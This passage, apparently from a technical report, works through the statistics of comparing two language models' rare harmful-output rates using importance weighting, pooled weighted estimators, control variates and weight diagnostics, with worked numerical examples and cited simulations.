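In the prompt with three possible responses, the first harmful response has probability 0.02 under both models, so it scores zero. The second has probability 0.01 under the candidate and 0.02 under the baseline, so it scores −0.01 / 0.03, or −1/3. If we draw one response from each model, the second harmful response appears 0.03 times on average. It therefore contributes 0.03 × (−1/3) = −0.01 on average, which equals the true difference of −1 percentage point.

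| | Candidate's response | Baseline's response | Variance per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired difference | 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 | 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 | 0.0675 |
| Pooled weighted estimator | 0.01/9 − (0.01/3)² = 0.0011 | 0.02/9 − (0.02/3)² = 0.0022 | 0.0033 |

The variance falls about 20-fold, so the developer needs about 260 responses from each model for 80% power instead of 5,300. As with IPS, the smaller figure is rough.

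IPS needed even fewer labels in this example, 385 from the baseline against about 520 from both models together, because the candidate is safer and the baseline gives the one informative response twice as often. Labelling the candidate's responses too helps when the candidate has a new way of causing harm. In the earlier variation, where only the candidate gave a third harmful response (with probability 0.03), IPS made the candidate look safer than the baseline. The pooled weighted estimator scores each copy of the new response +1, and its expected estimate is the correct 0.03 − 0.01, or +2 points. Detecting this difference takes about 640 responses from each model, compared with 1,860 for the paired difference. If the baseline gives the third response once in 100,000 tries instead of never, the only effect is that the score changes from 1 to 0.999.

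The calculation adds little work to an ordinary comparison, because the developer needs probabilities only for the harmful responses. In the earlier test with 4,400 prompts, the developer computes probabilities under both models for 66 responses instead of 8,800, though all 8,800 still need labels. To get a standard error, the developer adds up the scores of the harmful responses to each prompt and measures how much these sums vary from prompt to prompt.

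Weighting reduces the noise from sampling responses but not the noise from the choice of prompts. Both estimators are unbiased on every prompt, so the gap between the two rates varies across prompts in the same way for both. Suppose that in both the concentrated and scattered prompt sets from the first section, the candidate gives each harmful response half as often as the baseline, so every harmful response scores −1/3. With scattered harm, weighting reduces the number of prompts needed from 4,390 to about 550. With concentrated harm, the number falls only from 1,560 to about 860, because about half of the variance before weighting came from the choice of prompts.

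### Why the variance cannot rise in an A/B test

Jeunen proves that weighting of this kind never has a higher variance than the ordinary difference in averages, for any two systems and any split of users between them. His estimator also subtracts a constant, chosen to minimize the variance, from every outcome before weighting. Its variance is strictly lower than that of the difference in averages if the two systems share some action and the constant does not perfectly predict that action's outcome.

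The proof compares squared scores one response at a time. With equal groups, the ordinary estimator gives every response a squared score of 1, and the weighted estimator gives it s². The gap is

1 − s² = 4AB / (A + B)²

which is never negative, and is zero only if one of the models never gives the response. Multiplying this gap by the square of the label minus the constant, and averaging over responses, shows how much smaller the average square becomes. Both estimators have the same expected value, so Jeunen concludes that the one with the smaller average square has the smaller variance.

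The proof needs more care in one step, because subtracting a constant from every label changes the average square of the terms in the ordinary difference in averages, even though the difference itself stays the same. When the test has a fixed and equal number of responses from each model, the average square leads to the correct variance only if the constant is the mean of the two models' rates. The theorem still holds, because Jeunen's constant is the best one for the weighted estimator and so does at least as well as that mean.

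The theorem covers tests in which each user sees only one of the models. A developer who runs both models on the same prompts starts with a better estimator, the paired difference, which cancels some of the variation between prompts. Using a single constant for the whole test does not guarantee an improvement on that estimator.

### A constant for each prompt

Suppose both models always comply with a certain harmful request, using one of two wordings. The candidate uses the first wording 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the baseline does the reverse. Both labels are always 1, so the paired difference on this prompt is always zero. The pooled weighted estimator gives the first wording a score of +0.6 and the second −0.6. These scores cancel on average, but the two scores in a pair can add up to 1.2, 0 or −1.2, so weighting increases the variance per pair from 0 to 0.46.

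If even one prompt in a hundred behaved this way, the variance per pair over the whole list would rise by about 0.0046, which is a third of the paired difference's variance in the scattered example.

Konishi and colleagues concede the general point. The variance formula for the ordinary difference subtracts the sum of the two squared average rewards, and weighting makes the corresponding term smaller. They argue that the resulting loss is usually negligible because a new algorithm tends to perform about as well as the old one. This does not follow, since the term depends on how large the two averages are, not how close. For harm rates, the loss is small on most prompts only because most prompts rarely elicit harm.

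Subtracting a constant c from every label on the prompt before multiplying by the score can reduce the variance. Each response then contributes s × (h − c), and c is called a control variate. Like the constant in Δ-IPS, it cancels on average and adds no bias. In the example with two wordings, c = 1 makes every term zero, so the weighted estimator is as precise as the paired difference.

Setting c to the mean of the two models' rates on the prompt, m = (a + b) / 2, guarantees that weighting never increases the variance. Subtracting m from both labels leaves the paired difference unchanged, so we can compare the two estimators with m subtracted in both. Each variance is then an average square minus two squared averages, one for each model.

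The average square is smaller for the weighted estimator, for the reason Jeunen gives. The difference is the sum of 4AB / (A + B) × (h − m)² over all responses.

In the paired difference, the two averages are a − m for the candidate and m − b for the baseline, and both equal half of a − b. The weighted estimator's two averages also add up to a − b, but they need not be equal. Two equal numbers have the smallest sum of squares of any pair with the same total, so the weighted estimator subtracts at least as much from its average square as the paired difference does. Its average square is also smaller to begin with, so its variance cannot be larger on any prompt, or over the whole list.

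The developer has to estimate m. Gupta and Maji (2026) prove in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* that the weighted estimate stays unbiased whatever value one subtracts, as long as that value comes from data separate from the labels in the test. The developer can therefore estimate m from labels of earlier models' responses to the same prompts. A developer who draws several responses per prompt can also estimate m for each response from the labels of the other responses to that prompt. Using the response's own label would bias the result.

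A rough estimate is enough to keep the guarantee. With c = 0, weighting lowers the variance per pair on a prompt by

2 × o × (1 − a − b + o)

where o is the sum of 2AB / (A + B) over the harmful responses. This can be negative only if a + b is greater than 1, so plain weighting is safe on every prompt where the two models' harmful-output rates average 50% or less. By the same argument with harmless responses in place of harmful ones, c = 1 is safe wherever the rates average 50% or more. The developer therefore only has to know which side of 50% a prompt falls on. In a test of rare harm, c can be zero for nearly all prompts, and the few on which both models usually comply are easy to find from earlier results. On those prompts the developer also needs the probabilities of the harmless responses, which no longer contribute zero.

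Two simulation studies suggest that the choice of control variate can matter. Jeunen compared two systems that rank 25 items out of a catalogue of 100. Without a control variate, the weighted estimate had a far lower variance than the ordinary difference when the rankings were similar, but a higher variance when they differed strongly. Subtracting a separate constant for each position in the list kept the variance below that of the ordinary difference in all cases. In Gupta and Maji's simulations, a control variate that varied with the user and the action gave a lower error than a single constant in 58 of 60 settings, although the constant was often nearly as good. A predicted label for each response is also a finer control variate than a single constant, and doubly robust estimators are based on it.

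### How much overlap is worth in simulations

The saving depends on overlap, which is how similar the two models' probabilities are for the same responses. Sakhi and colleagues tested this with two simulated systems that choose among 10 actions and occasionally receive a reward. They measured the distance between the systems as the average of the importance weights' variances in the two directions, so identical systems have a distance of zero. The results below are for equal numbers of observations from both systems.

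| Distance between the systems | Variance reduction, clipped weights | Variance reduction, optimal weights |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 (0.27 exactly) | 13.29 times | 19.05 times |
| about 10 (7.9) | 2.69 times | 2.76 times |
| about 100 (79) | 1.11 times | 1.13 times |

The optimal rule is clearly better than clipping only when the systems are close. When they are far apart, both are nearly equivalent to the ordinary difference, so weighting hardly helps but does no damage. The gains were somewhat larger with unequal groups, because noise from the smaller group makes the ordinary difference less precise.

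This distance does not reliably indicate how much the variance falls in a comparison of harm rates, because it counts all responses. When harm is rare, the reduction depends on how similar the two models' probabilities are for the harmful responses. In the three-response example, the distance is about 0.008. If the candidate worded its refusals in a way that the baseline almost never does, the distance could be very large, but the harmful responses would keep the same scores and the variance would still fall 20-fold.

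Jeunen's main simulation tested whether the gain persists with many more actions to choose from. One system chose uniformly at random among 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 actions, and the other was increasingly likely to choose actions with higher scores. Each simulated test had 5,000 users, and Jeunen ran 1,000 tests per setting. The weighted estimator had a lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true difference) than the ordinary one, and its error approached zero as the two systems became alike. The advantage persisted at 5,000 actions, which is encouraging for language models, but a single prompt has far more possible responses than that. The number of actions also matters less than how far the two systems' probabilities diverge. Jeunen advises reading the results as a ranking of methods, not as a forecast of the savings in real tests.

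Gupta and Maji's simulations are closer to the harm problem in one respect, because the true difference was only about 0.005, the same as between rates of 1% and 0.5%. They used 25, 50 or 75 actions, yes-or-no rewards and 500 repetitions per setting. Balanced A/B, one of the methods they tested, is the pooled weighted estimator without a control variate. The ordinary difference had the highest error in every setting, and the published ratios imply that the pooled weighted estimator's mean squared error was between about a quarter and a half as large. With 10,000 observations, the pooled weighted estimator picked the worse system in 15% to 23% of tests, compared with 23% to 32% for the ordinary difference. Its power was still only 15% to 20%, compared with 6% to 10% for the ordinary difference, so 10,000 observations can be far too few even when the estimator makes them several times more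 informative.

Konishi and colleagues took real rewards from KuaiRec, a dataset from a Chinese video app that records how much of each of 3,327 videos each of 1,411 users watched. No entries are missing, so the true performance of any recommender is known exactly. They built artificial recommenders that favoured better or worse videos and simulated A/B tests between them. The ordinary difference needed 350 to 400 observations to choose the better recommender 95% of the time, and the pooled weighted estimator needed 100 to 200. IPS with data from only one recommender could also beat an ordinary A/B test. In 10,000 trials with two fairly similar recommenders, the A/B test picked the wrong one 27.5% of the time and IPS 9.1%.

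All four studies simulate problems that resemble recommendation, in which a system makes one choice, or one ranked list, from a known catalogue. They agree on the direction of the effect, which is mathematically guaranteed. The size of the saving depends on how similar two language models' probabilities are for the same harmful paragraph, which these simulations cannot show.

### Evidence from language models

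No published study appears to have tested the pooled weighted estimator on the harmful-output rates of two language models. Research on rare harmful outputs has mostly measured one model at a time, as Angell and colleagues did. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares another sampling method with theirs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using requests from a benchmark of harmful prompts.

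Work that compares language models with fewer labels relies mostly on coupling. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) reports estimates about as accurate as those from a full comparison. The method used roughly 80% of the scores on RewardBench, which tests whether models prefer the better of two responses, and 40% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

In the closest study to the harm problem, *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a model with versions of it that had been trained further. They drew a response from the original model and reused it for the updated model with probability A / B, where A and B are the updated and original models' probabilities of giving that response, or always if A was at least as large as B. Otherwise they drew a new response from those that the updated model was more likely to give than the original. When both models end up with the same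 text, its score cancels out of the comparison, so it doesn't need to be scored. The pooled weighted estimator also uses this ratio. It needs a label for every response, but it works on responses that the developer has already collected.

Zhang and colleagues had AI judges rate the quality of responses to ordinary prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, so their figures do not measure how many fewer scores a comparison of harm would need. However, they give a rare indication of how much whole responses overlap between related language models. In reinforcement learning runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, comparing the original model with the version after 10 training steps required 60% to 80% fewer scores than rating each distinct response once. The reduction was 15% to 23% after 50 steps and 6% to 7% after 250 steps.

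## How the saving shrinks as the models diverge

Zhang and colleagues' results show overlap between a model and its updated version falling quickly during training. How much this hurts the pooled weighted estimator depends on the log ratios of the harmful responses. When harm is rare and both models contribute equally many responses, the estimator needs the following fraction of the ordinary sample:

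fraction = the average of tanh²(ℓ/2) over the harmful responses from both models

This follows from the variance of the scores and is not a published theorem. When harm is rare, each estimator's variance is close to the average square of its terms. A harmful response has a squared score of 1 in the paired difference and s², or tanh²(ℓ/2), in the pooled weighted estimator. The pooled estimator's variance divided by the paired difference's is therefore about the average of tanh²(ℓ/2) over harmful responses.

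With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the paired difference has an average square of 0.015, and the squared averages that the formula ignores add up to only 0.000125. Sakhi and colleagues make the same approximation and cite online advertising, where few people click, as a setting where it is accurate. The formula also ignores variation between prompts, so it overstates the saving when harm is concentrated on a few prompts.

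The table gives the fraction when every harmful response has a log ratio of the same size. The last column applies this fraction to comparing harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5%, which ordinarily takes about 4,700 responses from each model.

| Size of ℓ (nats) | Ratio of the two probabilities | Fraction of the ordinary sample | Responses from each model, instead of 4,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0025 | – |
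| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.06 | – |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.21 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.58 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.82 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.97 | 4,600 |

The top two rows have no entry because they contradict the example, in which one model's harmful-output rate is twice the other's. That is impossible if neither model is ever more than 1.6 times as likely as the other to give a given harmful response.

For small log ratios the fraction is close to ℓ²/4, so halving the log ratios cuts the required sample to about a quarter. Nearly all of the saving disappears as |ℓ| grows from 0.5 to 3 nats. The sign of ℓ makes no difference, since a response that is much more likely under the candidate increases the required sample as much as one that is much more likely under the baseline.

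The developer has to compute tanh²(ℓ/2) for each harmful response before averaging, rather than average ℓ first. Suppose half of the harmful responses are equally likely under both models and the other half have log ratios of 20 nats in one direction or the other. The log ratios then have an average size of 10 nats, which would make pooling look pointless, but the fraction is 0.5.

### Why harmless text does not count

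The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two models are. The KL divergence of the candidate from the baseline is the average of ℓ over responses drawn from the candidate. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the models generally changes its value, because the average is then over the baseline's responses.

An overall KL divergence is a poor guide to the saving when harm is rare. It splits into two parts:

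KL = p_A × (average ℓ on the candidate's harmful responses) + (1 − p_A) × (average ℓ on its harmless responses)

Divergence on harmless responses doesn't affect the saving, because those responses score zero. Suppose the candidate differs only in how it phrases its refusals, so that ℓ is about 10 nats on 99% of its responses. The overall divergence is then close to 10 nats, but pooling saves just as much.

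The models can also diverge little overall but a lot on harmful responses, which is easier to miss. If 1% of the candidate's responses are harmful and ℓ averages 5 nats on those, they add only 0.05 nats to the overall divergence. The two models could look almost identical by this measure even though pooling saved only about 3% of the labels. Style changes that apply to all text, such as adding headings, also affect the harmful responses and reduce the saving.

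### The limit set by a real difference in rates

Even with excellent overlap, the saving has a limit if one model really is safer. The scores of the harmful responses have to average (p_A − p_B) / (p_A + p_B), because otherwise the estimator would be biased. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

fraction ≥ [(p_A − p_B) / (p_A + p_B)]²

If the candidate's rate is half the baseline's, the right-hand side is (1/3)², or one ninth. At best, pooling can therefore reduce the sample in the example from 4,700 responses per model to about 520.

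The developer gets this ninefold saving only if the candidate gives every harmful response half as often as the baseline does. If the candidate instead halves its rate by dropping half of the harmful responses and giving the rest as often as before, the fraction is one third and the test takes about 1,600 responses from each model. If it replaces all of the old harmful responses with half as many new ones, pooling saves nothing.

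In theory, one kind of training would produce the ideal case. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning (RL) that maximises a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial model. The best possible model under this objective multiplies the initial probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reward is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, every harmful response to a given prompt becomes less likely by the same factor. Real training stops well short of this optimum and rewards other things too, so a developer cannot count on such regular changes. The theoretical result is still a reason to expect more overlap after a targeted safety update than after a general one.

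When the two rates are close, this limit hardly matters. For rates of 1% and 0.8%, it is 1/81 of the original sample, which would reduce the sample from 35,000 to under 450. Overlap between the models limits the saving more, since log ratios of 1 nat already raise the required sample to about 7,500.

At the limit, the comparison requires 7.85 / (p_A + p_B) responses from each model, regardless of the gap between the rates. That is about eight harmful responses across both models, compared with about 70 for the ordinary test to detect that one model's rate is half the other's. Savings near the limit are only rough estimates because they are based on so few harmful responses.

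### Why long responses lose the saving

Log ratios add up over the tokens of a response. If the candidate makes each token 1% more likely than the baseline does, the log ratio grows by about 0.01 nats per token. After 300 tokens it is about 3 nats, and the response is about 20 times as likely under the candidate.

In practice, the log ratio rises at some tokens and falls at others. On the candidate's responses it rises on average, so its mean grows in proportion to length. If many tokens each contribute a little, the total ℓ is roughly normally distributed. If the two models also have equal harmful-output rates, e^(−ℓ) must average 1 over the candidate's harmful responses, so a mean of D nats implies a variance of 2D. D is the KL divergence between the two models' harmful responses, and it determines the fraction.

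| Divergence D on harmful responses (nats) | Length at 0.01 nats per token | Fraction of the ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 tokens | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100 tokens | 0.35 |
| 3 | 300 tokens | 0.68 |
| 5 | 500 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1,000 tokens | 0.96 |

At 3 nats the fraction is 0.68 here, compared with 0.82 when every log ratio is exactly 3. It is lower because the spread leaves some harmful responses with log ratios near zero. The saving falls to half the ordinary sample at about 1.7 nats.

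The saving can shrink faster, depending on how the differences between the models are distributed. Sakhi and colleagues describe two systems that repeatedly choose between two actions. The new system never takes one of them, while the old one takes it with a small probability ε at each step. If ε is 1% and each action is a token, the old system avoids that action for a whole sequence of n tokens with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 tokens, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. If harm is equally likely in every sequence, the pooled weighted estimator needs 5%, 46% and 91% of the ordinary sample size at these lengths. The divergence is again about 0.01 nats per token, but the saving shrinks faster than in the normal case because the new system can never produce most of the old system's long sequences.

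The saving can shrink more slowly if the candidate differs from the baseline mainly in how often it begins to comply with a request, and writes much the same text once it has begun. Most of the log ratio then comes from the first few tokens, so a long harmful response would reduce the saving little more than a short one. A developer can check this by adding up the log ratio token by token over a few dozen harmful responses.

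Sakhi and colleagues simulated a recommender that repeatedly chose among 10 items for users who got bored when they saw the same item again. They ran the experiment 500 times at each horizon of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, with 1,000 interactions per system in each test. IPS beat the ordinary difference at one step but became unstable as the horizon grew. The pooled weighted estimator was substantially better than the ordinary difference at moderate horizons, then deteriorated sharply at the longest ones.

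That deterioration arose because Sakhi and colleagues estimated the systems' probabilities from the logged data instead of reading them from the systems, and the errors compounded from step to step. It doesn't contradict the claim that pooling never does much worse than the ordinary difference, because that claim assumes exact probabilities. A version that moves the scores towards +1 and −1 when the ratios are likely to be wrong beat the ordinary difference at every horizon, though by less at the long ones. A long horizon only removes the advantage of pooling when the probabilities are exact, but it can also introduce a bias when they are inexact. A language model's response can easily be ten times longer than the longest horizon in this experiment.

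### How far apart related models are

No published study appears to report the divergence between two model versions on their harmful responses. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a general scale. They computed the log probabilities that many open models assign to the same 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They estimate the KL divergence as half the variance of the log ratio across passages, the same relation as in the normal case above.

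The medians are in bits per byte. Multiplying them by 972 bytes per passage and 0.693 nats per bit gives nats per passage. The last column shows how long a text would have to be to reach 1.7 nats if the divergence grew in proportion to length.

| Pair of models | Bits per byte | Nats per passage | Length at 1.7 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 7 | 220 bytes |
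| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in pretraining | 0.067 | 45 | 37 bytes |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 | 81 | 20 bytes |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 270 | 6 bytes |
| Before and after 8-bit compression of the weights | 0.44 | 300 | 6 bytes |
| Two unrelated models | 2.2 | 1,500 | 1 byte |

If these figures are taken at face value, pooling would save about 8% of the labels on passage-length responses from neighbouring late checkpoints, and almost none on passage-length responses from a model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuning row covers 66 pairs. Its mean of 1.5 bits per byte is far above the median, so some fine-tuned models had diverged from their original models much more than was typical.

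The figures may overstate the problem for harm comparisons. They come from existing text of many kinds, including some that neither model would be likely to write, and a chat model is usually far more predictable on its own responses. The variance across such mixed passages also includes differences between subjects, which would arise if, for instance, fine-tuning made all computer code less likely. Kishino and colleagues found nearly the same distances with a second random set of passages from the same collection, but did not test other kinds of text.

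The compression row is the most surprising, because 8-bit copies behave almost like the originals, which is why developers use them. Within three families of models, the compressed copies had all shifted in nearly the same direction, which suggests that compression makes small systematic changes that add up over a passage. A barely noticeable change in a model's behaviour can therefore still remove the overlap that pooling depends on.

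Zhang and colleagues' experiment is more relevant here because it used responses that the models had generated themselves, although the prompts were ordinary ones. Its savings imply that the original and updated models could share at least 60% of their responses after 10 training steps, but at most about 13% after 250. (A saving of 7% compared with rating each distinct response once corresponds to sharing about 13%.) Pooling saves a share of the labels between this overlap and twice the overlap, because 2AB/(A + B) lies between the smaller of A and B and twice that value. If harmful responses overlapped to the same extent, pooling would save at least 60% of the labels after 10 steps and at most about a quarter after 250.

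The training method probably matters as well as the amount of training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that RL on a model's own responses tends to find solutions close to the original model in KL divergence, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) can end up arbitrarily far away. The paper measures divergence on the task being trained, which may differ from the divergence on harmful requests.

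Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the remaining tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B lowered average accuracy on these other tests by 28 to 39 percentage points, while RL lowered it by at most 3.4 points. The gap persisted in most settings when RL was run without the KL divergence penalty, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to RL's training on the model's own responses.

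This is only indirect evidence about overlap, because a model can keep its accuracy and still word everything differently, and Chen and colleagues found that divergence from the initial model did not always go together with forgetting. But their supervised runs used responses written by a larger Llama model, and a candidate trained that way would probably pick up that model's wording along with its answers. Pooling therefore looks most promising when the candidate comes from a short RL run from the baseline, and among the least promising when the candidate was fine-tuned on another model's text.

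### How many baseline responses reuse needs

IPS uses only the baseline's responses and loses accuracy much faster as the models diverge. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating a general average takes a number of responses roughly equal to the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions, provided the log ratio does not vary too much around its mean. For a rare event, where the error must be small relative to the true rate, the divergence to use is between the target distribution restricted to the event and the baseline distribution.

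In a harm comparison, the restricted distribution is the candidate's distribution of harmful responses. It gives each of them its usual probability divided by p_A, so its log ratio to the baseline is ℓ + log(1/p_A). Averaging and taking the exponential gives

n ≈ (1/p_A) × exp(average ℓ on the candidate's harmful responses)

The factor 1/p_A is the average number of candidate responses per harmful one. Ordinary sampling from the candidate needs a sample much larger than this, and IPS needs one much larger than n. Using the baseline's responses instead of the candidate's therefore multiplies the threshold by the exponential factor. If p_A is 0.1% and the average log ratio is 3 nats, the threshold is about 20,000 baseline responses, compared with 1,000 from the candidate. It rises to about 150,000 at 5 nats and 22 million at 10 nats.

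A safer candidate can have a negative average, which lowers the threshold. If it gives every harmful response half as often as the baseline, the average is −0.69 nats and the threshold is half of 1/p_A, which equals 1/p_B. Beh and colleagues prove that the threshold can never be lower than 1/p_B, since a sample without harmful responses cannot be used to estimate the candidate's rate.

They also replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. A harmful response with weight w adds w/n to the estimate, which is w / (n × p_A) as a share of the true rate. The IPS estimate converges to the true rate if and only if this share becomes negligible for practically all of the candidate's harmful responses. An average log ratio can fail to show that the share is still large for a minority of them.

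When the log ratios are normally distributed and the divergence is 3 nats, their standard deviation is 2.4 nats, so about one in six of the candidate's harmful responses has a weight above 230. With 20,000 baseline responses and a true rate of 0.1%, one such response would add more than 11 times the true rate to the estimate. Most samples contain none of them, and the estimate is typically around half the true rate. The sample would need several million baseline responses for each harmful response in the five sixths with lower weights to add only a small fraction of the true rate.

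Having many harmful responses in the sample doesn't guarantee an accurate IPS estimate either. If the baseline's rate is also 0.1%, those 20,000 responses contain about 20 harmful ones, enough to estimate the baseline's own rate to within about a quarter of its value. Beh and colleagues prove that the IPS estimate can fail to converge even as the expected number of harmful responses grows without limit.

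Other results suggest similar sample sizes. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves a lower bound that holds for samples of any size. With fewer responses than roughly the exponential of the divergence, there is at least a 50% chance that either the weights sum to too large a value or the estimated average log ratio is wrong.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, use the average weight instead of the exponential of the average log ratio. They show that a sample much larger than the average weight is enough to estimate any bounded quantity with self-normalised weights. The average weight is always at least as large as the exponential of the average log ratio. When the log ratio is normally distributed, the average weight is the square of that exponential, so it is about 400 instead of 20 at an average log ratio of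 3 nats.

The two differ because a few enormous weights dominate the average weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that a calculation based on the variance can therefore greatly overstate how many responses a usually accurate estimate needs. A developer who wants to report a standard error still has to use the average weight, because the standard error depends on it. In the earlier labelling comparison, when the two rates were equal, IPS needed fewer labels than fresh pairs only if the average weight was below 5. In the normal case this means a divergence below 0.8 nats, which at 0.01 nats per token limits responses to fewer than 80 tokens.

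### Two different ways to fail

At 10 nats, the pooled weighted estimator is nearly the same as the paired difference, so computing the probabilities gives the developer a saving of only 4%. Sakhi and colleagues point out that the weighted and ordinary estimates are identical if the two systems have no actions in common.

IPS on the same two models would need tens of millions of baseline responses to estimate a rate of 0.1%. With fewer, it usually estimates a rate near zero for a candidate that is as harmful as the baseline. Clipping the weights would prevent the occasional huge estimate, but the usual estimate would still be too low because the baseline's responses do not include the kinds of harmful response the candidate typically gives.

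If the probabilities are exact and the prompts seldom elicit harm, a developer can therefore pool the two models' responses at little risk, even without knowing how much the models overlap. To rely on the baseline's responses alone, the developer would need to know the log ratios on the candidate's own harmful responses, and measuring those requires sampling from the candidate and labelling its responses.

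## Detecting and handling sharp differences in output

Importance weights often reveal when two models differ too much for reweighting to work. A developer can check the weights before labelling any responses, because they depend only on the responses and the probabilities the two models assign to them.

Suppose that, of 20 baseline responses, eight have a weight of 0.1, four have 0.3, four have 0.5, and the last four have 1, 2, 3 and 8 respectively. The weights sum to 18 and their squares to 79.4.

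| Check | Calculation | Result | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 18 / 20 | 0.9 | close to 1 |
| Effective sample size | 18² / 79.4 | 4.1 of 20 | no agreed minimum |
| Largest weight's share | 8 / 18 | 44% | below 1% |
| Pareto tail index | average of ln(w/0.5) over the four largest weights | 1.66 | below 0.7 |

The average of 0.9 looks reassuring, but its standard error is 0.4, so it says very little.

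The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes it as a common diagnostic and uses it in training language models, where a few samples can dominate an update. Sanz-Alonso suggests a version based on KL divergence for weights with infinite variance. That version gives an effective sample size of 7.1 here.

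Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a variance-based check will very probably pass at some sample size that does not depend on how different the two distributions are. They proposed replacing such checks with the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and proved that this share must become small for the estimate to converge.

The tail index k measures how slowly large weights become rarer. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, estimate it by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. With S weights they use the top S/5 or 3√S, whichever is fewer, which here means four. The table uses a simpler formula, Hill's estimator, which compares those four with the fifth-largest weight. The variance is infinite if k is above 0.5, and so is the mean if k is 1 or more. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues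 found estimates usable up to about 0.7. Smaller samples need a stricter limit, which *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives as 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) for samples below about 2,200. That is 0.67 for 1,000 weights and 0.23 for 20. (A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its weights cannot literally have infinite variance if the baseline supports them all. A high k still means that the largest weights so far are a poor guide to the next one.)

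Weights for language models often fail these checks badly. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studied systems that draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reweighted the records of 500 patients to evaluate a language model's treatment choices. The effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient accounted for 63% of the total weight.

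### When every check passes

An estimate can be wrong even when checks on the weights give good results. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own check, in which the sampling distribution is uniform over N points and the target puts about half of its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that point, every weight is about 0.5 and the largest share of the total weight is tiny. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be about 0.5 instead of 1.

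When harm is rare, even the average weight may not reveal a kind of harm that the baseline almost never produces. Suppose a baseline and a candidate both give familiar kinds of harmful response 0.5% of the time. The candidate also writes malware 0.5% of the time, which the baseline does once in a million responses. For all other responses, the log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. A typical sample of 5,000 baseline responses then has an effective size of about 3,900 and a tail index near zero, and the largest weight is about 0.1% of the total. The average weight is about 0.995, with a standard error of 0.008. Every check passes, and IPS estimates the candidate's rate at about 0.5%, although the true rate is 1%.

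The developer would need about 90,000 baseline responses for an 80% chance of detecting that the average is half a percentage point too low. These responses would not need labels, so this is feasible when the weights vary as little as they do here. It is not feasible for long responses, whose weights vary too much.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* shows how misleading a high effective sample size can be for language models. It compared five configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, using GPT-5's quality scores as the trusted labels. The baseline was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different seed, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful configuration.

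With the raw weights, the three configurations that really differed from the baseline had effective sample sizes of 0.4% to 0.7%. Smoothing the weights so that they depended only on a cheap AI judge's scores raised this to 82% to 95%. But the reweighted estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs of configurations correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Scoring fresh responses from each model with the calibrated cheap judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

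*Causal Judge Evaluation* attributes the failure partly to unreliable probabilities, since even the identical copy had an effective sample size of 26% instead of 100%. Another cause it gives is poor coverage, measured as the share of baseline responses whose average log probability per token meets a threshold that 90% of the candidate's own responses meet. Coverage was 80% for the copy but 19% to 49% for the other configurations, and the paper advises against reweighting below 70%.

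Smoothing can also raise the effective sample size without adding any information. If it set every weight to 1, the effective sample size would equal the full sample size, and every candidate would receive the baseline's score. A developer should therefore run the checks on the raw weights.

The 70% threshold does not apply to harm rates. It was set for detecting differences of about two points on a 100-point quality scale with 5,000 prompts, and it is based on all responses, most of which are harmless.

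### Checking the harmful responses

The checks are more relevant when the developer repeats them on the harmful responses alone. Suppose two of the 20 responses above are harmful and have weights of 0.1 and 3. The IPS estimate is 15.5%, and 97% of it comes from the response with weight 3. If both harmful responses instead have weights of 0.5, they contribute equally, and the weight of 8 does not affect the IPS estimate because it multiplies a label of zero.

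Vehtari and colleagues also recommend checking the product of weight and outcome. If the outcome can be zero, they replace the outcome with √(1 + outcome²). For a harm label of 0 or 1, this factor is 1 or about 1.41, so the check gives nearly the same result as checking all the weights alone. The developer therefore has to fit a tail separately to the weights of the harmful responses, and with 20 harmful responses that tail contains only four weights.

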